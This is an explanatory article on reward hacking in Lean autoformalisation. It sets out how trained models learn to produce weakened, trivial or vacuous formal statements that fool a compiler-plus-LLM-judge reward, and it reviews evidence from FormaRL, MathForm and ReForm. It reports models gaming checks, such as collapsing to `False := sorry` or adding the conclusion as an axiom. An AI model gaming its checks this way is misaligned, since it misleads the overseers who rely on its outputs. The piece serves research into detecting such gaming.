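# Reward hacking of LLM judges in autoformalisation

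## Faithful, weakened and trivial formal statements

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of mathematics from natural language into a formal language that a computer can check. In most current work that language is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Other proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar. Mathematicians want formal versions of their theorems so that a computer can check every step of a proof. AI developers want them as training problems for theorem-proving models. People have formalised too little mathematics by hand to supply enough of these problems, so language models now do much of the translating.

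Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original theorem. A model asked to formalise a theorem can therefore produce a statement that Lean accepts but that is weaker than the theorem, or trivial.

### What Lean checks

A small theorem will serve as the example: if n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1. The proof by hand is short. An odd n has the form 2k + 1, so n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1), and since one of k and k + 1 is even, the product is a multiple of 8. In Lean the theorem looks like this:

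```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

The first bracket makes n an integer. The second adds the hypothesis, named h, that n is odd. The conclusion follows the colon, and the symbol ∣ means "divides". Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. Here the proof is just `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept a theorem without a proof. `sorry` uses an axiom that can prove anything, according to the Lean manual, so it should not appear in finished work. A user can finish this theorem by replacing `sorry` with `exact Int.eight_dvd_sq_sub_one_of_odd h`, because Mathlib already contains the same fact. Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib, lists it under that name.

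Models that formalise statements usually put a placeholder where the proof would go. In *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026), for instance, the model must output a single theorem ending in `:= by sorry`, with no proof steps or comments.

When Lean compiles such a file, it checks that `Odd` exists, that it applies to integers, and that `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` is a statement that can be true or false. A misspelt `Odd` produces an error, and so does `8 ∣ Odd n`, since "n is odd" is not a number. If a real proof replaces `sorry`, Lean's kernel, the small trusted core of the system, also checks every step. Lean never receives the English sentence, so none of these checks involve it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

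*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for autoformalisation. Lean certifies two of them, that the code is well typed and that the proof has no gaps. The third is semantic correctness, which means that the formal theorem has the same content as the source, "neither adding assumptions nor dropping conditions". The fourth is faithfulness to the original proof's strategy. No algorithm can decide the last two in general, so a person or a model has to judge them. On ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level problems cited in the paper, the best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the source only 11.2% of the time, so fewer than one in five of the statements that compiled were correct.

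### Seven versions of one theorem

A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the natural-language source. The Lean code above is faithful, and each of the other versions in the table differs from it in one place. In every version, n is an integer.

| Version | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Compiles? | Easy to prove? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | `Odd n` | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Fairly, but the proof needs the fact that k(k + 1) is even | Nothing |
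| Smaller conclusion | `Odd n` | `4 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Yes, by expanding the square | A factor of 2, and the only step that takes an argument |
| Added hypothesis | `Odd n` and `4 ∣ n - 1` | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Yes, by expanding the square | 3, 7, 11 and half of all odd numbers |
| Contradictory hypotheses | `Odd n` and `Even n` | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Yes, from the contradiction | Everything: no integer qualifies |
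| Conclusion assumed | `Odd n` and `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Yes, by repeating the hypothesis | Everything |
| Conclusion of True | `Odd n` | `True` | Yes | Yes, in one word | Everything |
| Redefined term | `Odd n`, where `Odd n` now means n = 1 | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | Yes | Yes: 8 divides 0 | Every case except n = 1 |

The compile column has the same entry all the way down.

The versions with a smaller conclusion and with an added hypothesis are weakened statements. They claim less than the source, but they still claim something, and a student could reasonably be given either as an exercise. The smaller conclusion is harder to spot, because oddness, divisibility and n² − 1 are all in place and only a digit has changed. But that change removes the part of the theorem that needed thought, since it is easy to see that 4 divides 4k(k + 1).

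The last four versions are trivial statements, which can be proved without using any mathematics from the source. The one with contradictory hypotheses is also vacuous. No integer is both odd and even, so no n satisfies the hypotheses, and any conclusion follows from them, including n = 17.

A redefinition is different in kind, because the damage lies outside the theorem:

```
namespace Exercise

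def Odd (n : ℤ) : Prop := n = 1

theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry

end Exercise
```

Inside the namespace, a named region of the file, the local `Odd` takes precedence over Mathlib's. The theorem's text is identical to that of the faithful version, so a reader who looks only at the theorem will accept it. The only defence is to read every definition it depends on or compare those definitions with trusted ones. The Lean developers provide a tool for this comparison, called comparator, but somebody must first write the trusted version.

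These patterns occur in practice. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave two models 303 logic puzzles to formalise and prove. In one set-up, GPT-5 was supposed to prove a statement it could no longer change, but it sometimes added axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. The experiment involved prompting but no training.

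### False statements and unrelated ones

Replacing 8 with 16 in the theorem "8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" makes it false, since 3² − 1 = 8. Deleting the hypothesis that n is odd also makes it false, since 2² − 1 = 3. Both false statements still compile in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to reading claims about Lean, gives an example that is harder to spot, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem over Lean's natural numbers. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

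A false formal statement cannot be proved, so if a later stage of the pipeline attempts a proof, the attempt fails and may prompt someone to investigate. A weakened or trivial statement passes that stage, usually more easily than the faithful statement would have.

Unrelated statements are a separate category. "There are infinitely many primes" is true, has real content and compiles, but it does not formalise a claim about odd squares. A weakened statement keeps part of the source's claim and drops the rest. Any two theorems imply each other, so defining a weakened statement as one that the source implies, but that does not imply the source, does not work for theorems.

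The distinction matters for how people test judges. *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes wrong statements by corrupting right ones in six mechanical ways, and illustrates most of them on a problem in which a cone with base area 30 and height 6.5 has volume 65. Changing 30 to 31, squaring the base area, or replacing an equals sign with "not equal" makes the statement false. Pairing the problem with a formal statement from elsewhere makes it unrelated. Adding an unused variable leaves the meaning unchanged. Changing the variables from real numbers to integers makes the statement vacuous, because Lean rounds the integer quotient 1 / 3 down to 0, so the volume comes out as 0, which contradicts a hypothesis that it is positive. None of the six gives a weakened statement on this problem, so a judge could catch every corruption that matters here without being tested on weakened statements,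 which a prover could go on to prove.

### The semantic judge and the reward

Human experts can compare a formal statement with its source, but not as fast as a model in training produces statements. The usual substitute is a semantic judge, a second language model that compares the two and outputs a yes-or-no verdict on whether they mean the same thing. This verdict is called the consistency check.

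Judges receive different instructions. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), two judges each grade the statement from 0 to 10, ignoring the proof, and a translation counts as faithful only if it compiles and both grades are at least 9. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), the judge must interpret each statement according to Lean's definitions. A common error involves subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A statement fails if this changes its meaning for values it allows. (The example theorem would still pass over the natural numbers, because an odd n is at least 1.) A separate score covers missing content, so a statement can pass this check and still omit part of the source.

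To turn the judge into a training signal, developers multiply its verdict by the compiler's. Write x for the source and y for the formal statement. Then the standard reward is

r(x, y) = C(y) · S(x, y),

where C(y) is 1 if y compiles and 0 otherwise, and S(x, y) is 1 if the judge accepts y as a rendering of x and 0 otherwise. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained formalisers on this reward. The same pair of checks appears in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a larger system that also writes proofs.

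The compiler check C depends only on the formal statement y, so a single statement that compiles earns full marks from the compiler for every source in the dataset. Only the judge's score S connects the formal statement to the source mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested what happens without the judge by training on compilation only. The policy, as the model in training is called, quickly learned to produce one simple statement regardless of the problem. Its output compiled 100% of the time and passed the consistency check 0% of the time. In their example, from an exercise in complex analysis, the policy produced a theorem named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` whose entire content is `False := sorry`. `False` cannot be proved, but this did not affect the score because `sorry` stood in for the proof. When they instead kept the judge and removed the compiler, the policy copied the English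 problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of these answers, but only 0.27% compiled in Lean.

### How training uses the reward

In reinforcement learning, the training software samples a group of answers from the policy for each source, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely and the others less likely. Huang and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used groups of eight. If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer gets a relative score of about +2.65 and the others each get about −0.38. If all eight earn the same reward,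 their relative scores are all 0 and the rewards don't change the parameters.

The arithmetic is the same whether the successful answer is faithful or trivial. Suppose a source is so hard that seven attempts at a faithful statement fail to compile, while the eighth answer is a trivial statement that the judge wrongly accepts. The trivial statement gets the whole +2.65. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for computer programs, describes the same hazard: a vacuous specification that verifies can outscore a meaningful one that fails, so the policy may learn to produce vacuous ones. The patterns it covers are `requires false`, which corresponds to contradictory hypotheses, and `ensures true`, which corresponds to a conclusion of `True`. Both earn zero by rule.

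### Reward hacking and honest error

Reward hacking is learning to get a high reward without doing the intended task. Many writers also call it specification gaming, though some use that term only for a trained model's behaviour in use, as in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective r\*, which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward that stands in for it. Hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy while r\* gets worse. In autoformalisation, r\* is 1 for a faithful statement and 0 for any other, and the proxy is C · S.

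Under a stricter test that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, and that *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises, a proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The judge fails this test if it accepts even one unfaithful statement. For example, a policy that writes a faithful, accepted statement half the time and something that doesn't compile the other half has an expected reward of 0.5. If it instead always writes one trivial statement that the judge wrongly accepts, its reward rises to 1 while the faithful share of its output drops from half to 0. C · S is therefore hackable in principle for any judge that makes such mistakes, and measurements show that real judges make many. Whether training actually produces such a policy is an empirical question.

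An honest translation error can produce the same text as reward hacking. Suppose a model writes `(n : ℝ)` in the example, making n a real number. Mathlib's *Even and odd elements in rings* defines an element a as odd if a = 2k + 1 for some k of the same type. Here k can be any real number, so every real number is odd. Every real number is also a multiple of 8, so the wrong symbol makes the theorem trivial. A model might write ℝ out of habit after seeing many problems about real numbers, even if the training reward did nothing to encourage it.

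An ordinary error reflects what the model doesn't know, and it may lower the score as easily as raise it. In reward hacking, an error becomes more frequent during training because it raises the score. Showing this requires counting the error before and after training, and checking meaning independently of the judge. Kim and colleagues instead call an error gaming if it lets a proof compile when a faithful formalisation would not have, and they treat a mistranslation that blocks the proof as a failure of ability. Their definition sensibly doesn't depend on intent, but it classifies single outputs, so a lucky slip such as the real-number version could count as gaming.

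The text of a flawed formal statement may not show whether the flaw comes from reward hacking or from the model's limited ability. For the exercise "if f is holomorphic and its imaginary part is constant, then f is constant", Huang and colleagues give a typical output from a policy trained with both checks. Read literally, the hypothesis meant to express "holomorphic" requires every set of complex numbers to be open. A single point is not open, so the hypothesis is false and the statement is vacuous. The hypothesis about the imaginary part requires only that equal values of f have equal imaginary parts, which holds for every function. The judge could have let this pattern through and training then reinforced it, but it seems more likely that the 7-billion-parameter model never learned to write "holomorphic" in Lean.

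Formal statements can be weakened even when no one makes an error. Of the about 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

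There are three main views on the reward C · S. Some consider a compiler plus a judge adequate, and Huang and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking when they reviewed outputs by hand after training. Others expect models to learn during training to exploit errors the judge misses. In Wang's runs on school arithmetic, a fixed judge accepted a growing share of answers while the share of correct ones stayed flat or fell. A third group, including many working mathematicians, believes that only a person reading the formal statement can settle what it means.

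## The view that a compiler and a judge make an adequate reward

Developers who train on the reward C · S know that the judge makes mistakes, but argue that these do little harm as long as the judge accepts faithful statements far more often than unfaithful ones. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for most of their training. It accepted 77% of correct statements of undergraduate problems and about 6% of deliberately corrupted ones. At those rates, a statement that compiles earns an average of 0.77 if it is faithful and about 0.06 if it is not. The judge's errors add noise, which slows learning, but on average training still moves the policy towards faithful statements.

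This argument assumes that the errors are spread fairly evenly. If the judge accepts some kind of unfaithful statement nine times in ten, that kind earns more reward than a faithful statement, and training will favour it once the policy starts producing it. Average error rates don't show whether such a kind exists. The best support for the view therefore comes from training runs in which the reward rose and people then checked the results.

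### FormaRL's gains from 859 problems

Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model with no special training in formalisation. Their 859 training problems came from two benchmarks, miniF2F (school and competition mathematics) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). Both benchmarks include Lean versions written by people, but FormaRL doesn't use them, so the problems count as unlabelled. On each pass through the problems, the policy generated four statements per problem and DeepSeek-V3 judged them. The training run was small, with three passes producing about 10,300 statements.

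They tested the result on ProofNet and on 1,000 problems from uproof, a new collection of 5,273 problems from 14 university textbooks. The uproof results matter more, because the policy had trained on the ProofNet problems. The judge for testing was a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they gave the same base model supervised training on 25,200 pairs of problems and Lean statements. The table shows results for one attempt per problem. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of compiled statements that the judge accepted.

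| Test set | Model | Compiles | Compiles and judge accepts | Accepted share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Before training | 6.73% | 4.04% | 60% |
| ProofNet | Supervised training | 35.85% | 18.87% | 53% |
| ProofNet | FormaRL | 35.58% | 26.15% | 73% |
| uproof | Before training | 3.7% | 2.4% | 65% |
| uproof | Supervised training | 20.4% | 7.5% | 37% |
| uproof | FormaRL | 18.6% | 9.6% | 52% |

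Much of the gain over the untrained model is in compilation, which rose about fivefold on both test sets. Judge error can't explain this rise, because Lean checks compilation. The comparison with supervised training is more informative about meaning. On ProofNet the two trained models compile equally often, but the judge accepted 73% of FormaRL's compiled statements and only 53% of the supervised model's. On uproof FormaRL compiled slightly less often but still passed both checks more often. With sixteen attempts per problem its lead grew, with pass rates of 33.6% for FormaRL and 21.2% for the supervised model.

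During FormaRL training, the share of compiled statements on uproof that the judge accepted fell from 65% to 52%. This doesn't necessarily mean the policy got worse at preserving meaning, because the untrained model compiled only 37 statements in 1,000, and those were probably the easy ones.

FormaRL also helped a model that already specialised in the task. RAutoformalizer, which had supervised training on 243,000 pairs, rose from 6.2% to 11.9% on uproof with one attempt per problem. With sixteen attempts, it rose only from 24.4% to 25.7%.

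### Training with one check removed

FormaRL rewards a statement only if it passes both the compiler and the judge. Its policy collapsed to `False := sorry` without the judge and copied out the English problem without the compiler. Each check blocks the exploit that the other allows. One statement can't match hundreds of different sources, so a judge that compares it with each source will reject it nearly every time. Copied English reads correctly to a judge, but Lean can't parse it or resolve invented names such as `Re_constant f`, which appears in the printed example.

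FormaRL strips out comments before the judge reads the statement, so a policy can't fool the judge by writing the English problem as a comment above a trivial theorem. The judge does see the theorem's name, but it still rejected the collapsed policy's `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, which nearly described its exercise about a constant imaginary part.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* also reports that rewarding compilation alone produced valid statements with no relevant meaning. To prevent this kind of collapse, its training adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. FormaRL has no such penalty, which may be part of why its policy collapsed so completely. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the opposite case, a reward for meaning without a compiler. A second model translated the Lean back into English,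 and the reward measured how close the result came to the original. In some cases the second model returned the original sentence word for word, which earned a perfect score however bad the Lean was. The author proposes adding the compiler to the reward next.

These experiments show that the reward needs both checks, but they provide much less evidence about weakened statements. The policy could settle on `False`, which is a false statement rather than a weak one, because the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could prove the result. Training would favour easily proved statements only if a later stage rewarded proofs, or if those statements happened to be easier to write in valid Lean. A judge can also easily reject `False` as a translation of a theorem in complex analysis. It is harder to notice that "4 divides n² − 1" has replaced "8 divides n² − 1", and the experiments with one check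 removed didn't test that.

### The manual review

Language models graded FormaRL's output in both training and testing, so Huang and colleagues also reviewed some of it by hand. They selected 100 statements from RAutoformalizer, as a baseline, and 100 from the Qwen model they had trained with FormaRL. The percentages below are shares of the statements that compiled.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the test judge | Gap |
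|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

RAutoformalizer was trained with supervised learning and had no judge to exploit, so its gap of 12.4 points reflects the test judge's ordinary leniency. A policy that had learned to fool judges should show a larger gap, but FormaRL's was slightly smaller. People also passed more of FormaRL's statements than RAutoformalizer's. Huang and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

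That is a fair description of the numbers, but a review this small would probably have missed a moderate amount of hacking. The judge's figures can't come from 100 statements, since 50.4% of 100 isn't a whole number. Both figures match, to one decimal place, the judge's results on the full uproof test with sixteen attempts (24.4 / 65.2 = 37.4% and 33.6 / 66.7 = 50.4%). So the judge apparently graded around 650 statements from each model, while people graded about 100. With those sample sizes, the gap changed by −0.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it could have doubled undetected. Even the 13.8-point lead that people gave the FormaRL model is only just outside its margin of error.

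The baseline is also a problem because RAutoformalizer is a different model with a different training history, so the review doesn't compare the policy before and after training. If the untrained Qwen model had a gap of 5 points, for example, a gap of 11.6 after training would be a large increase.

The review also used a different judge from DeepSeek-V3, which had supplied the reward. If the policy had found a trick that worked only on DeepSeek-V3, people and the review's judge would both have rejected the resulting statements. Both pass rates would have fallen, and the gap between them would have stayed about the same. The review can therefore detect only tricks that fool both judges.

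Two other results in the paper are arguably better evidence against reward hacking than the manual review. In one, Huang and colleagues used three different judges to grade the same statements from RAutoformalizer and from a second FormaRL policy, trained from DeepSeek-Math-7B. On uproof, the FormaRL policy led RAutoformalizer by 2.4 points under the usual test judge, 1.1 under GPT-4o and 0.3 under DeepSeek-V3. If training had taught the policy to exploit DeepSeek-V3's particular weaknesses, its lead should have been largest under that judge, but it was smallest. However, the lead under DeepSeek-V3, 5.4% against 5.1%, is only three problems in 1,000. On ProofNet, the policy led by at least 9 points under all three judges.

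The other result comes from a run in which the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the reward and also graded the test. This set-up should make hacking easy to see, because any weakness the policy found would raise its test score directly. With sixteen attempts per problem on uproof, the judge accepted 39% of that policy's compiled statements, compared with 50% for the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3. The weaker judge seems to have produced a policy that compiled more often and was less careful about meaning. It doesn't seem to have produced one that was good at fooling that judge. (The comparison isn't perfect, because a policy that compiles more often is also attempting harder problems.)

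Many of the accepted statements were wrong even without reward hacking. If the reviewed statements were typical, the judge passed about 50 of every 100 compiled statements and people passed about 39. At least 11 or 12 of the 50 statements the judge accepted, or 23% or more, were therefore unfaithful. The true rate is probably higher, because the judge also rejects some correct statements. A reward can improve a policy and still leave a training set in which about a quarter of the statements are wrong.

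### MathForm's training run

Later projects have kept FormaRL's basic method. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* adds a graded score from a judge to the two pass-or-fail checks. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pass-or-fail rule unchanged, with a stronger model and far more preparation.

The first step was to build a set of about 367,000 problems with Lean statements. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote each statement using definitions retrieved from Mathlib, then revised it for up to three rounds after feedback from the compiler and a judge. In one example, the judge caught a weakened statement. In the source, a subgroup K is normal (a symmetry condition) in a larger subgroup H. In the first Lean version, K is normal in the whole group G, a stronger assumption that makes the theorem weaker. This version compiled, but the judge identified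 the exact discrepancy, and the second version was correct.

Supervised training on these pairs turned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, into a capable formaliser. Reinforcement learning then used 3,000 problems, with eight statements sampled for each. The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any group of statements that all pass or all fail.

Those 3,000 problems make the run a fairly demanding test. Pu and colleagues started from problems for which their pipeline had never produced an accepted statement, then kept the ones that looked hard but within the model's reach. They also removed problems with several reasonable formalisations. On problems this hard, the only accepted answer in a group may well be a false positive, and it then receives most of the credit.

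Reinforcement learning raised the average pass rate on six benchmarks from 66.53% to 72.37% and the compilation rate from 84.38% to 88.06%. The largest gain was on FATE-X, the hardest of three test sets in abstract algebra, where the pass rate rose from 25% to 37%. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, the compilation rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the share that passed the judge rose by only 4. On FATE-H, the algebra set of middle difficulty, the share of single attempts that passed rose during training from 0.30 to about 0.40, along with the reward. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward reflects real performance.

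The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because related models produced both curves. The reward judge was gpt-oss-20b and the evaluation judge was gpt-oss-120b, both from the same OpenAI family and given the same prompt. The larger model had also generated the statements used in the supervised stage. If both judges miss the same errors, a policy that exploits this will raise both the reward and the test score. When Pu and colleagues built the dataset, they chose a judge from another family so that it wouldn't favour statements from a related model, but they didn't take this precaution when they evaluated the trained model.

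The scoring rule for the six-benchmark average is also generous. It counts a problem as passed if the judge accepts any one of eight attempts, so the judge has up to eight chances to wrongly accept an unfaithful statement. Huang and colleagues avoided this by sending the judge only the first attempt that compiled.

The human evaluation in the appendix doesn't have these problems. Two experts read one randomly chosen attempt per problem from FATE-M, the easiest algebra set, and FATE-H, and settled disagreements by discussion.

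| Model | FATE-M: compiles | FATE-M: faithful | FATE-H: compiles | FATE-H: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 42.67% | 36.00% | 16% | 12% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 75.33% | 68.00% | 38% | 27% |
| ReForm-32B | 78.67% | 74.00% | 50% | 41% |
| MathForm-8B | 86.67% | 76.67% | 54% | 42% |

MathForm came first on both sets against models four times its size, but it beat ReForm-32B by only four problems out of 150 on FATE-M and one out of 100 on FATE-H. With eight attempts and the automatic judge, the leads had been about 9 and 11 points. The change in the number of attempts or a judge that favours MathForm could explain the difference. MathForm's lead also comes from compiling more often. Among the FATE-M statements that compiled, experts found 94% of ReForm's faithful, compared with 88% of MathForm's.

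At the end of Pu and colleagues' training run, the automatic check passed about 40% of single attempts on FATE-H, and the experts passed 42%. This is the most encouraging result for the view, though the paper doesn't draw attention to it. If the policy had learned to fool the judge on a large scale, the judge's pass rate should be well above the experts'. With 100 problems the margin of error is about 10 points, so a small amount of hacking is still possible. The table also has no row for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 30% to 40% people would have confirmed.

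### Rewarding accurate self-criticism

ReForm, the runner-up in that table, has a more elaborate reward. In *REFORM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a formal statement, then criticise and correct it repeatedly within a single answer until the model finds nothing wrong.

If the reward depended only on the final statement, the model could write empty approval instead of real criticism without directly losing any reward. Chen and colleagues therefore use two kinds of reward. The final statement earns 1 if it compiles and a judge called CriticLean-14B accepts it. Each criticism along the way earns 1 if another model, Qwen3-235B, rates it as accurate. A criticism earns nothing if it misses a real error, invents one, or marks the work as finished too early.

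The training algorithm then works backwards from the end of the answer. Write r_t for the reward at step t and G_t for the credit that the step receives. Then

G_t = clip(r_t + γ · G_{t+1}, 0, 1),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and "clip" cuts any value above 1 down to 1. The last step, the final statement, simply gets its own reward. Take an answer with two rounds. The first criticism correctly finds an error (1), the second wrongly approves the revised statement (0), and the final statement fails (0). The credits for the first round, the second round and the final statement are 1, 0 and 0. A reward on the final statement alone would have given the good criticism nothing. Clipping matters because the credits would otherwise add up, and an answer with ten accurate criticisms would earn far more than an answer that was right the first time. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the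 pass rate on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, fell from 57.3% to 48.9%.

They also trained versions without the reward for criticism and without any reinforcement learning. The figures are pass rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
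| Plus reward for the final statement | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Plus reward for accurate criticism | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |

The reward for criticism made no difference on the first two benchmarks and added about 5 points on PutnamBench. The gain on AIME 2025, a school competition, was two problems out of 30. Training also reduced the share of answers with only one round from 86.3% to 70.6%, and a few answers ran to four or five rounds, although the supervised examples never had more than three.

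Rewarding criticism makes the model check its work, but it still learns a judge's standard. If Qwen3-235B overlooks some kind of error, a criticism that correctly points it out counts as inaccurate and earns 0, so the policy would learn to overlook that kind of error too.

To show that their results didn't depend on one judge, Chen and colleagues graded everything again with CriticLean-14B. They call this judge independent, but it had supplied the training reward for final statements. Qwen3-235B, the default test judge, had graded the criticisms, and a version of the same model had generated the supervised examples. Comparing the two judges' scores gives no clear sign of hacking either way. Averaged over the four benchmarks, CriticLean-14B scored the smaller ReForm model 6.0 points higher than Qwen3-235B did, and a rival of the same size 2.8 points higher. The difference was 0.5 points for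 the larger ReForm model and 6.4 points for its rival.

The human check is the best single piece of evidence for the view. Annotators with experience in Lean graded the smaller model's final statements for all 430 problems in the miniF2F and ProofNet test sets. They passed 86.1% on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet. Qwen3-235B had passed 87.7% and 65.6%, and CriticLean-14B, the judge with the most direct influence on training, had passed 92.2% and 69.4%. CriticLean-14B's pass rate was therefore about 6 points too high on miniF2F and matched the annotators' rate on ProofNet, though equal rates can hide errors that cancel out.

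The same team found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written Lean statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. The trained model's error rates were slightly lower, at 13.9% and 30.6%. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same problems, and the annotators counted some differences of convention as errors, such as a formal statement that includes an answer the question leaves open. Even so, the human-written statements were no more accurate here, which weakens the case for calling this reward inadequate.

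As with MathForm, nobody graded the model by hand before reinforcement learning. So the 6-point excess on miniF2F could reflect leniency that CriticLean-14B had from the start, or the policy could have learned to produce it.

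## The view that training finds the judge's blind spots

The case for using a compiler and a judge depends on the judge having no blind spot large enough for training to exploit. Critics of the reward C · S expect training to find one, because it samples the same kinds of answer thousands of times and makes the rewarded kinds more common.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall learning or make it collapse. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded a particular word ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When another such trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

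### How a wrong statement earns reward

Training reinforces a wrong statement only if the policy samples it and the judge accepts it. Even a severe blind spot in the judge does no harm if the policy never writes the pattern that exploits it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in their mathematical model of GRPO, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

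Suppose the policy writes N statements per training step, a share p of them show some wrong pattern, and the judge accepts a share f of those. The pattern then earns, on average,

N · p · f

rewards per step at the start of training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the product p · f the pattern's exposure, and they predict that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

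This hypothetical example uses 256 statements per step and invented percentages. One pattern is a tautology, such as a conclusion of `True`. The other drops a condition from the conclusion, so a theorem that a function is continuous and bounded becomes a theorem that it is continuous. Dropping a hypothesis instead would make the statement stronger, and often false.

| Pattern | Share of statements | Statements per step | Judge accepts | Rewards per step |
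|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology | 2% | 5.1 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Dropped condition | 15% | 38.4 | 30% | 11.5 |

The judge is worse at catching tautologies, but dropping the condition earns more than five times as much reward because the policy does it far more often. If these numbers are at all typical, a policy will learn to weaken statements subtly before it learns to write trivial ones. Reviewers who search only for statements like `True` could then find nothing while the policy gets steadily worse.

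Real models produce partly correct statements much more often than empty ones. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the resulting statements. A "partial" statement typically captures the main idea but misses some conditions.

| Model | Faithful | Partial | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 46.8% | 2.2% |
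| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 24.3% | 47.9% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.7% | 28.8% | 20.2% |

For GPT-5, a judge would have to accept vacuous statements at about 21 times the rate of partial ones for the two to have equal exposure. The factor is about 9 for Goedel-Formalizer, but only 1.4 for the weakest model. The prediction that subtle errors come first therefore depends on starting with a fairly competent policy. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Lean experts sorted the failures of another specialised model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, on competition problems. The largest group (57%) was wrong, missing or incomplete statements, and 7% had additional hypotheses.

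These figures are only a rough guide to exposure. Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate the classifier against experts, and some partial statements are too strong rather than too weak. The classifier also graded statements that don't compile, which earn nothing under C · S. For this reward, p should count only the statements that show the pattern and compile. The compilation requirement probably favours trivial statements, because most compilation failures in Lee and colleagues' tests came from invented names and missing algebraic structures, and a conclusion of `True` involves neither. Rewarding proofs as well would favour trivial statements further, a hazard that *SpecRL* describes.

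### What one acceptance is worth

Exposure is a count of rewards, but GRPO doesn't give every reward the same weight. An answer's advantage, which is its score relative to its group, depends on how many of the group's other answers the judge accepted.

Take a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q. The mean reward is q, so each accepted answer is 1 − q above the mean and each rejected answer is q below it. The squared differences add up to

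8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q).

Dividing by 7, the usual convention for a sample of eight, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

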